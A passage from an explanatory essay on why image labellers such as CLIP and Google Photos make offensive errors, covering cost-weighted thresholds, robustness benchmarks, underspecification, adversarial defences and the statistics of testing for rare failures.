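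In a forced choice like this one, CLIP can choose an offensive label because that label fits the picture well or because the correct label fits badly. The second reason may explain the crime labels on White portraits. In a separate test, CLIP named the correct racial category for only 58.3% of White portraits, compared with 91.3% of all the others combined. People seldom mention in a caption that somebody is white, so "White man" may have fit these portraits too poorly to outscore "criminal". OpenAI didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the animal labels on Black portraits, where the correct category seems to have fit better.

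OpenAI tested the effect of adding a missing label. People under 20 had received the most animal and crime labels, so the researchers added "child" to the list and repeated the test. For ages 3 to 9, the share of portraits with an animal or crime label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. For ages 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and for people in their twenties it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%.

No rate rose, and none could have if each picture gets the label with the highest score, because a new label can take pictures from the old labels but can't move a picture from one old label to another. The size of the fall had to be measured, and it was large for a change that left the model's weights alone. Many of those children had got an insulting label because the list had no suitable word for them. OpenAI's figures for this second run combine animal and crime labels and break them down only by age,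 so they don't show whether the gap between Black and other portraits narrowed.

Adding ordinary words is thus an alternative to blocking bad ones, though someone must notice which word is missing. Adding options can also reduce accuracy. When Radford and colleagues had CLIP choose captions for scenes from surveillance cameras, it chose the right one 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when they added a wrong caption that was close to the right one, such as a parking lot with a red car instead of a white one.

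### Repeats of the test

The 14.4% figure comes from testing one version of one 2021 model with one list of words. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) reports repeating the test with the same animal and crime words on FairFace portraits, and CLIP gave animal labels to fewer than 1% of them. OpenAI had used a large version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, while the 2022 paper's baseline was the smaller ViT-B/16. The wording may also have differed, since the 2022 paper placed each label inside a standard phrase and found that accuracy dropped significantly without one. Either difference could explain much of the gap. A developer who read only one of these results might think the problem trivial or refuse to use the model at all, depending on which result it was.

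Both tests deliberately put insults on the list of labels the model could choose, which photo apps don't do. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used a design closer to ordinary use and to the Google Photos case, where "gorilla" was on the list because people photograph gorillas. It classified videos of people with the standard 1,000 ImageNet labels and counted a result as harmful if most of the model's top five labels were harmful. It compared groups by age, gender and skin tone, and also tested BLIP2, a newer model that can write captions.

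CLIP is old by the standards of 2026, but later models have reused its image encoder, the part that processes images. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that the makers of BLIP and LLaVA, two models that combine vision with language, used CLIP's encoder without retraining it and trained only the language part. If the encoder represents some faces as too similar to animals, a language model built on it starts with the same error. The language model may learn to correct the error, but only a test of the whole system would show whether it has. The paper's own tests used short captions and close-up faces, which holiday snapshots often lack, and it warns that its results may not carry over to other uses.

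### What balanced data changes

The usual explanation of the 2015 error is that the training photographs included too few Black people, which implies that including more would fix it. One could test this by training the same model twice, changing only the share of Black people in the data, and comparing how often each version labels people as animals. Google has published no such experiment, but experiments on related questions give some idea of what to expect.

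The simplest experiment changes the picture and leaves the training data alone. For the thermometer labelled as a gun, AlgorithmWatch compared the picture of a dark-skinned hand holding it with a version in which the hand's skin tone was altered. The labels differed even though the object and the grip were the same. This is good evidence that skin tone affected the label in that picture, but a single picture can't show how often this happens or which part of the training caused it.

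FairFace provides evidence about the effect of balancing training data, because it has a smaller proportion of White faces than earlier collections. In OpenAI's comparison, FairFace's model identified gender correctly for 94.2% of White portraits and 94.4% of the others. Accuracy was almost equal, but the model was still wrong for nearly 6% of each group. Balancing the data can remove a gap between groups and still leave the model too inaccurate for uses in which one mistake does serious harm.

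OpenAI also used FairFace to adapt models already trained on less balanced data, both its own and others'. It kept each model fixed and trained only a simple final classifier on the FairFace portraits. For CLIP, this reduced the error in classifying gender from 2.9% to 2.1% for Black women and from 4.7% to 3.3% for White women. With the same kind of classifier trained on the same portraits, a model pre-trained on Instagram pictures still misclassified 9.9% of Black women, nearly five times CLIP's rate, and 7.5% of Black men. Training the final classifier on balanced data couldn't make up for what the Instagram model had failed to learn about these faces.

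The final classifier helped far more with the racial categories. CLIP's accuracy on White portraits rose from 58.3% to 93.4%, presumably because the examples taught it which faces are labeled "White" in FairFace. These figures combine the effects of a balanced training set and of practice at the exact task. They also cover only gender and race. A model can't learn to tell people from gorillas using a collection made up entirely of human faces, because it needs varied pictures of both, including dark and blurred ones.

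Correcting one bias doesn't necessarily correct a related one. *A Prompt Array* tries to reduce gender bias in CLIP by adding learned values to the text of each label. These values were trained on FairFace, and the rest of the model was left unchanged. The treated model gave fewer crime labels than the original but slightly more animal labels, though the rate of animal labels was under 1% for both. A team trying to reduce animal labels would have had to measure them separately to find out that this method didn't help.

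### Counting some errors as far worse than others

If changes to the data can't eliminate every error, developers can try to make the remaining errors as harmless as possible. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because its penalty depends only on the score the model gives the right label, regardless of which wrong label it chooses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed the Google Photos error in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and proposed that training should penalize some errors far more than others.

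The effect on a labeller follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a photograph shows either a person or a gorilla, and that the probability of a gorilla is p. Let L be the cost of calling a person a gorilla, and B the cost of failing to label a real gorilla. If the product shows the label, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it hides the label, the expected cost is pB. Showing the label is the cheaper choice when

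(1 − p)L < pB, which is the same as p > L / (L + B).

When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, which is the default in Google's on-device labeller. AWS's default of 55% would be right if a false label did about 1.2 times as much harm as a missing one. If L is a million times B, the threshold is 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.999999. As L grows further, the threshold approaches 1. The shares computed by a model like CLIP never quite reach 1, so the rule ends up never applying the label, just like the blocklist. Google's 2023 explanation, that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm, expresses the same inequality.

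Under this rule, the case for the block depends on how bad the error is compared with failing to label a gorilla, and on how sure the model can be. People who disagree about the block may disagree about either one. An advantage of a high threshold over a block is that a sufficiently good model can label gorillas again.

Raising the threshold hides offensive labels but, like blocking them, leaves the model's associations in place. Radford and colleagues had CLIP label photographs of members of the US Congress. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

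The rule works at a million to one only if the model's scores are calibrated at that extreme. Suppose the model gives a "gorilla" score of 0.999999 to a group of pictures of which only 99.9% show gorillas. That calibration error is small by most standards, but one picture in a thousand shows a person, so showing the label has an expected loss of 1,000B, while hiding it has an expected loss of just under B. The rule would still show the label. Checking such a score against real frequencies also takes a huge number of test photographs. CLIP's shares aren't meant as probabilities of this kind, since they change whenever a developer adds a word to the list.

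The costs are a problem too. With many labels, the product should show the label a that minimises

Σ_y q(y) C(a, y),

where q(y) is the probability that the right label is y, and C(a, y) is the cost of showing a when y is right. The order matters, because calling a person a gorilla is an insult and calling a gorilla a person is merely silly. A system with 20,000 labels therefore has 20,000 × 19,999 possible confusions, or about 400 million. Somebody who priced one every second, day and night, would need nearly 13 years.

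Developers can save work by setting one high penalty for a whole group of errors, such as labelling any person as any animal. That would have covered both the gorilla label and the portrait of William Damien's grandmother that came up under "dog". It wouldn't have covered the thermometer, where the label was insulting because of what it implied about the person holding it. Few people would have thought to set a penalty for that confusion before the pandemic. The penalty can also depend on who is in the picture, since the word "monkey" doesn't carry the same history when applied to a white toddler. Russell accepted that nobody could write down all the penalties in advance. He suggested that the system should treat them as uncertain and ask people about them, which would help with the confusions that somebody, or the system, raises.

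### Putting the costs into training or applying them afterwards

Developers often account for the seriousness of different errors in training, as well as in the rule for showing a label. They make the more serious errors count for more in the objective function so that the model learns to avoid them. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in two applications and found that it made the results worse, even when they gave those errors the same extra weight in judging the results.

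Their leading example is pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case can threaten a patient's life, while a false alarm is an inconvenience, so suppose that a miss is 99 times as costly. By the same rule as before, a doctor should act on any probability of pneumonia above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Autor and colleagues compared two ways of getting there. In one, they trained a neural network with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. In the other, they trained the same kind of network with equal weights and adjusted its predictions afterwards. If q_y is the network's probability for class y and w_y is the weight of that class, the adjusted prediction is

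p_y = w_y q_y / Σₖ w_k q_k.

They did the same for three other chest conditions and for two sets of small photographs, where they gave the high weight to the class hardest to recognise. They trained each version five times. The table gives the average loss on test data, measured with the unequal weights, so lower is better in both columns.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
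|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat, among 10 classes | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree, among 100 classes | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Neutral training did better on average than weighted training in every case. In all but infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The benefit for decisions was smaller, as expected, because improving a probability changes a decision only if the probability crosses the threshold. On a score that counts each correct classification by its weight, pneumonia improved from 0.292 to 0.309 and maple trees from 0.960 to 0.969, while infiltration and cardiomegaly didn't change.

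This happens because a classifier must both learn to tell the classes apart and choose an answer given what it has learned. Unequal weights lead it to the right choice but reduce the reward for learning. For example, suppose half the training pictures show people, half show gorillas, and the model can't yet tell which are which. Its best answer on every picture is a probability of 0.5 for "person" if the weights are equal, and 0.99 if "person" is weighted 99 to 1.

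Suppose the model could learn a feature that sorts the pictures into two equal groups, one with 90% people and the other with 10%. With equal weights, the best answers become 0.9 and 0.1, and the average loss falls by 53%. With the 99-to-1 weights, they become 0.999 and 0.917, and the loss falls by only 31%. The weighted model was already answering "person" nearly every time, so learning the feature helps it less. With million-to-one weights, the feature would reduce the loss by only 12%. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so a flatter slope gives it a weaker signal for learning the feature.

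Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because engineers would have to reduce the learning rate to compensate, and the shape of the loss would stay the same. However, Autor and colleagues note that weighted training might do better on a task where the early learning is very easy, because the weighted loss is steeper than the ordinary one at extreme probabilities.

The experiments have limits that matter for photo labels. They cover two applications and a ratio of 99 to 1, far below the million to one in the calculation above. They used one weight for each class, whereas Russell's proposal needs a cost for each pair of classes, which the paper covers only in theory. The paper also leaves aside fairness between groups and robustness to distribution shift, the main worries about a labeller used by a billion people. The reported losses come from the best point in each training run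 as judged on the test data, which makes both methods look better than they are but probably doesn't favour either one.

Earlier research had mostly found that it made little difference at which stage the costs were applied. Autor and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Toon Vanderschueren and others, which concluded that using the costs in the decision mattered more than whether they were also used in training. Nobody in this debate defends ignoring the costs altogether. In the new experiments, too, weighted training did significantly better, as measured by the unequal costs, than neutral training with no adjustment.

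The experiments don't undermine Russell's claim that some errors should count for far more than others, or the threshold that follows from it, but they cast doubt on his choice to apply those penalties during training. Applying them afterwards also lets a company change L, or account for an insult it had missed, without retraining the model. A company that has already trained with class weights may not have to retrain either. It can divide each class's predicted probability by that class's weight and rescale the results to add up to 1. In theory this recovers the underlying probabilities, but the company would have to check them against real frequencies.

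An adjustment can only work with the probabilities it receives. If a model assigns "gorilla" a probability of 0.9999999 for a badly lit photograph of a Black man, the label passes even the million-to-one threshold. To prevent that, the model must have learned to recognise him as a person, or at least to give "gorilla" a lower probability when the picture is too dark to tell.

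## Experiments on how trained models behave under changed conditions

An image model may be given photographs unlike those it was trained on, such as badly lit ones. To prepare for this, most developers rely on a rule of thumb, which is to collect more data, test candidate models on a benchmark (a fixed set of labelled examples used across the field) and release the one with the highest score. Researchers have checked how well this works by changing the test given to finished models.

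### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years, so the models might have come to suit those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by following the original method to make a new test set of 10,000 pictures. Ben Recht had called for better empiricism with Rahimi two years earlier. The team took photographs from Flickr, ImageNet's source, and used only ones uploaded in about the same period as the originals. At least ten paid online workers judged each picture under instructions close to the original ones, and the researchers then removed wrong labels by hand.

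Every model did worse on it, most of them by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had only been fitting the old pictures, later models would have gained less and less on the new ones. The team found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. One entry, which used random features, the kind of method that had won Rahimi and Recht their prize, ranked 31st on both the old and new tests.

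Chance could explain a difference of only about one point. Recht and colleagues think the main cause was a slight difference in which pictures got into the set. They recorded what share of the workers had picked each photograph as an example of its label, and built two more test sets from pictures that more workers had picked. On their first set, where the average share was 73%, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower when the share was 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same website, yet the choice of set affected scores more than the choice of network among all those since AlexNet that the team tested. A benchmark score of 83% therefore helps a developer choose between models, but it is a poor estimate of how often the chosen model will be wrong.

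Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how the ranking could survive. Suppose each classifier has a single skill s, each picture has a difficulty τ, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives cumulative probabilities for a normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

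Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Harder pictures raise μ and lower every classifier's accuracy, but the more skilled classifier stays ahead. The team presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It is useful because it makes explicit the assumption developers make when they choose by benchmark, that classifiers differ in only one respect that matters. If this were true, two classifiers that scored equally on one test would score equally on every other.

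### What broader training data improves

The straight line also gave researchers a way to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions. For each model f they calculated its effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed one, and β gives the accuracy that the line predicts. A model with ordinary robustness has ρ = 0, however accurate it is.

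Developers had designed 86 of these models to be robust, for example by training them on distorted pictures. Most of the techniques gave no robustness to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs or household objects in unusual positions. Coping with artificial noise and blur was at most a weak sign that a model would cope with real variation. Only larger and more diverse training data helped with several natural changes, and the gains were small. The best models beat the line by one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million Google pictures fell slightly below it.

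CLIP, released the next year, closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It lost 6 points of accuracy on the rebuilt test, while most ImageNet models lost 12. But CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so these results didn't show which difference made it more robust.

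In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP's robustness came from its captions or its pictures. They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the captions and another on the usual labels, using the same pictures. Learning from captions did not make the model more robust. Earlier work had already ruled out the quantity of data as the cause, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but does not change the relation between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy under changed conditions. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the pictures accounted for almost all of the improvement. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use varied pictures that nobody had sorted into classes.

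This is good evidence for the rule of thumb, and the kind of controlled experiment that Rahimi had asked for, but the result depends on the choice of baseline. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes work that measured the same shifts with a collection of Flickr pictures as the baseline instead of ImageNet, and found no model, CLIP included, significantly more robust than the rest. There is also no one kind of data or model that does best under every shift. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found that different shifts tend to disadvantage different kinds of model, which makes it hard to improve on all of them together.

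CLIP's developers also found that the model read printed text well but classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a basic statistical method applied directly to the pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no images like these digits. They wrote that CLIP does little to address brittle generalisation and instead relies on the training data being so large that every new input will resemble something in it, an assumption they called naive.

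Fine-tuning can also make a model lose robustness it had gained. Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained model by training it further on pictures for their own task. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives results for a version of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and for WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Test pictures | CLIP | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT |
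|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Sketches | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| Photographs that an older network got wrong | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% |

A team that compared the first two versions on ImageNet would release the fine-tuned one, which is 13 points better. The rebuilt test would support the same choice, because its pictures are so similar to ImageNet's. Users with paintings in their libraries would get a model that is 12 points worse on them. WiSE-FT recovers most of that loss and keeps the gain, but the team would discover the loss only by testing on pictures unlike ImageNet's.

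### Results for recent models

Some older tests no longer measure what they used to. ImageNet-C, a popular one, adds blur, noise or simulated weather to photographs, but the huge web collections now used for training contain many such pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore devised six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers parts of it with stickers. The researchers tested 58 image classifiers and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories, such as "primate".

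The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead. The models had probably never seen these distortions, so this is stronger evidence that broad training works than a high score on blurred pictures would be. Individual models still had severe weaknesses. One large CLIP-style model got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right, but 88.2% when a checkerboard of light and shade covered them and 24.6% with the stickers. Training on the distortions raised its score with stickers to 67.4%, so many of the pictures it had failed on still contained enough information to identify them. Li and colleagues also found that models and people tend to fail on different pictures. Their agreement was between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. A person would therefore be bad at guessing which pictures in a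 photo library the model will get wrong.

Newer image encoders have overtaken the best model of 2019 on the rebuilt ImageNet test without training on ImageNet's labels. *TuringViT* (2026) reports scores between 74.7% and 78.0% for five of them. Their ranking changes on sketches, where the encoder that scored 78.0% got 73.6% right and one that scored 77.4% got 75.5% right.

*AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for general-purpose models from autumn 2026 on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. Each kind has an ordinary version and one that the paper classes as out of distribution. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 80.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 87.6% to 73.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and from 71.3% to 48.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. As on the rebuilt ImageNet test, the models kept the same order and the strongest lost the least accuracy,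 though its error rate still rose from 7.4% to 19.4%.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures that are closer to everyday photographs than puzzles are. Its roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions concern everyday objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. The ten vision-language models in the study did notably worse on these questions than on ordinary items, even though all the objects belong to common categories. The team selected the pictures partly by finding ones that other models matched poorly with their labels, so the questions are hard by design, and the results don't show how often such pictures turn up in ordinary use.

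### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that real classifiers can tie on one test and differ on others, which cannot happen in the skill-and-difficulty model. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. They used the same data, code and settings each time and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

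| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Household objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The falling averages show a weakness that all the copies share. The new finding, in the last column, is that copies with almost the same ImageNet score differed over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures. A copy's exact ImageNet score didn't reliably predict its score on the distorted pictures. More data didn't remove the effect. The team fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model that had first trained on 300 million pictures. These scored 86.2% on ImageNet, again with a spread of 0.1 points, but their spread on altered contrast was 1.9 points.

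D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. A training procedure searches for weights that give a low average error on pictures like the training ones. Many different sets of weights do, and the procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Misleading data is a different and better-known problem. One skin cancer classifier, for instance, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model trained on those pictures could use the ink to improve its accuracy on them. With underspecification, a good model and a bad one fit the data equally well, so the data provide no basis for choosing the good one.

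Two models with the same test score can perform very differently when conditions change. Suppose that 1% of the test photographs are dim. Model A is right on 90% of all photographs, dim or not. Model B is wrong on every dim photograph and right on 90.9% of the others, so it also scores about 90%. If 30% of a user's photographs are dim, model A is still right 90% of the time, but model B is right only about 64% of the time. A test score is an average weighted by how common each kind of photograph is in the test, so errors on rare kinds barely lower it.

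The team found similar effects in medical software. They trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease, and two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic with the fifth type could not assume that a threshold chosen on the other four would give the intended error rate. Across ten copies of a model for skin conditions, accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall, so some copies would have looked fairer than others. This evidence is weaker because chance could account for most of the variation, and the team calls the result exploratory.

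If the rate at which a photo labeller labels people as animals varies in the same way, a company could retrain its model on the same photographs and get the same test score but a different rate of these errors. The company would need to recheck any fix on each new version.

These results are more consistent with the stable ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet test than they may seem. Recht and colleagues compared models whose accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, a range wide enough for differences in general skill to outweigh all others. The 50 copies differed by fractions of a point. A team choosing a model to release is usually comparing a few good candidates with similar scores, which is where the benchmark helps least. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a preliminary workshop paper on medical imaging, concludes from simulations that variation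 between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for each application, and extra training requirements to rule out the bad solutions. They think these requirements need not reduce accuracy. A kidney-injury model predicted just as well on the usual test after they removed the time of day from its training records, so that it could no longer rely on when hospitals run their blood tests. But a good result on one stress test was often a poor guide to results on another, so developers have to think of each requirement and test it separately.

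### Defences against adversarial changes

None of the tests described so far used changes chosen to defeat a particular model. An adversarial change is a small alteration to an input that an attacker computes to cause a mistake. In a well-known case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and the model that had recognised the panda then labelled it a gibbon. Attackers usually compute the alteration with gradients, as in training, but they keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to increase the error.

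Broad training data gives little protection against attacks. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, the same version of CLIP dropped from 68.4% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.00% under attack, and its accuracy under attack was still 0.00% after fine-tuning.

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples and supported most of them with experiments in which known attacks failed. Others then attacked those defences with methods adapted to them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detection methods they examined. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which hid the model's mistakes without removing them. The researchers estimated the gradient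 in other ways and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more, even though the inventors had tried adapted attacks on their own defences.

Altogether, 30 of these 32 defences failed wholly or partly, though all had looked effective in their inventors' own tests. The researchers chose which defences to examine, so the failure rate across the whole field may differ. Published defences for language models have also often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

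The approach that has held up best is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of strong attacks on every entry. In its best-known category, the attacker may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. One of the leading models in 2024 got about 94% of unaltered pictures right and about 74% of attacked ones. That is real progress, but on a simple task, since the pictures are tiny and fall into only ten classes. The benefit also doesn't carry over reliably to natural changes. When Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained model on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, its accuracy was almost exactly what they would have expected from an ordinary model with the same score on the original set. Taori and colleagues found that such models were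 steadier than expected between neighbouring video frames, but usually less accurate.

Even the 74% is only an upper limit. A model's true accuracy under attack is the share of pictures for which no permitted change causes a mistake. Each successful attack proves that a change that causes a mistake exists for that picture, but a stronger attack might find changes that this one missed and so lower the figure. Only a defence that comes with a proof gives a lower limit.

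Stress tests on natural images have the same asymmetry. Researchers can use them to show that broader data raises average accuracy over the shifts they have collected, and one bad result is enough to refute a claim that a model copes with dim light. But passing any number of tests can't rule out a failure that nobody tried to produce.

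## What test results and service records can establish about rare failures

Stress tests and attacks look for failures on purpose, so they don't show how often a failure will happen in ordinary use. To estimate that, a tester can draw cases at random from ordinary use and count how many go wrong. This needs no theory of the model, because the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. It works very well for common failures, but as failures get rarer, the number of cases needed soon becomes the main problem.

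### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each case with probability p, and that the cases are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be a strange coincidence. By the usual convention, a tester who wants 95% confidence excludes every value of p for which a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. The highest value that remains satisfies

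(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without failing, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. The limit is about 3% after a hundred clean trials and 0.3% after a thousand. The 95% means that a tester who always uses this method will set the limit below the true rate at most one time in twenty. If the system fails once in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with three failures it rises to about 7.8/n.

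The rule helps readers interpret zeros in published results. In OpenAI's test of CLIP, the model gave animal labels to 0.0% of the East Asian portraits. If the seven groups were about equal in size, that means none of roughly 1,400 portraits, and the true rate could still have been about 1 in 500. The 44 images in the 2023 test of photo apps could have ruled out only error rates above about 7%, even if every image had shown a person and the apps had displayed all their labels.

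### Counting errors in billions of photographs

Google said in 2024 that people uploaded more than 6 billion photographs a day to Google Photos. If its labeller called a person a gorilla once in a billion photographs, it would make about six such errors a day. To exclude a rate that high, Google would need about 3 billion trials without an error. It receives that many photographs in half a day, but somebody has to check the labels. One person checking a photograph every second without a break would need 95 years. If the checkers noticed only half of the model's errors, Google would need 6 billion trials. A second model could check the labels faster, but it would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

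Complaints from users cost much less to collect, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that anyone checked the results and found them correct. Aspinall (2024) reports in *Improved search in Google Photos* that nearly half a billion people search their photographs in the app each month. They are a minority of its users, and a wrong label may go unnoticed until somebody searches for that word. Aspinall also says that Google's staff review answers from Ask Photos only when a user sends feedback or, rarely, to deal with abuse. This protects privacy, but it means the company can't simply count its errors.

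Margaret Mitchell, who had worked with the Photos team, described an even rarer error in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). She said that with billions of users, a glitch that happens to one person in a billion will still surface, and called it "the poisoned needle in a haystack". Limiting errors to one user in a billion is a much stricter standard than limiting them to one photograph in a billion, because each user has many photographs. Six billion uploads a day from 1.5 billion users is about four each, or nearly 1,500 a year, so an error that affects one user in a billion each year happens about once in 1.5 trillion photographs. To rule it out, Google would need more than 4 trillion trials without an error, or two years of uploads.

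Testers need fewer checks if they know which photographs cause errors. Suppose that all the errors occur on one kind of photograph, such as dark-skinned people in dim light, and that this kind makes up 1% of uploads. An overall error rate of one in a billion is then one in 10 million for these photographs, and checking 30 million of them would be as informative as checking 3 billion uploads at random. The reduction depends on the assumption about where errors occur, which is already a small piece of theory about how the model fails.

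Much smaller tests can still find common errors. Former employees told The New York Times that Google missed the gorilla problem before launch because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature. By the same formula, a company needs about 3,000 testers to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects one user in 1,000. The testers must also resemble the users, since 3,000 testers with almost no photographs of Black people would probably have missed the gorilla problem too.

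### Flight software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic long before neural networks were common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average 10 billion hours between failures, so a single copy on test would take over a million years, on average, to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

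Developers repair a program as they test it, and reliability growth models use the pace of past improvement to predict the repaired program's failure rate. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this on data from an earlier experiment. As the developers of one program removed its bugs, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0026 by the third stage and to 0.00077 by the sixth. The logarithms of these figures lie roughly on a straight line, so Butler and Finelli extended it. At ten inputs a second, the flight target is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, and the line reaches that rate after 23 bugs are removed. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take an average of 340,000 years, and the results for the other five programs in the experiment were little better.

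Redundancy reduces the testing needed to establish a very low failure rate only if the programs can be assumed to fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, and they fail independently, both will fail together only once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can assume independence, because programmers may make the same mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. Showing by experiment that joint failures are this rare takes as much testing as showing it for a single program.

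They found one exception, which is a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which gets ten or more inputs every second. A photo labeller comes closer to this exception because it handles each picture separately and developers can run as many copies as they like. However, Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

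Testing is still useful for more modest targets. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try where they can.

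Driverless cars made the question urgent for the public. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, took the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the standard to beat. The rule of three then gives

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

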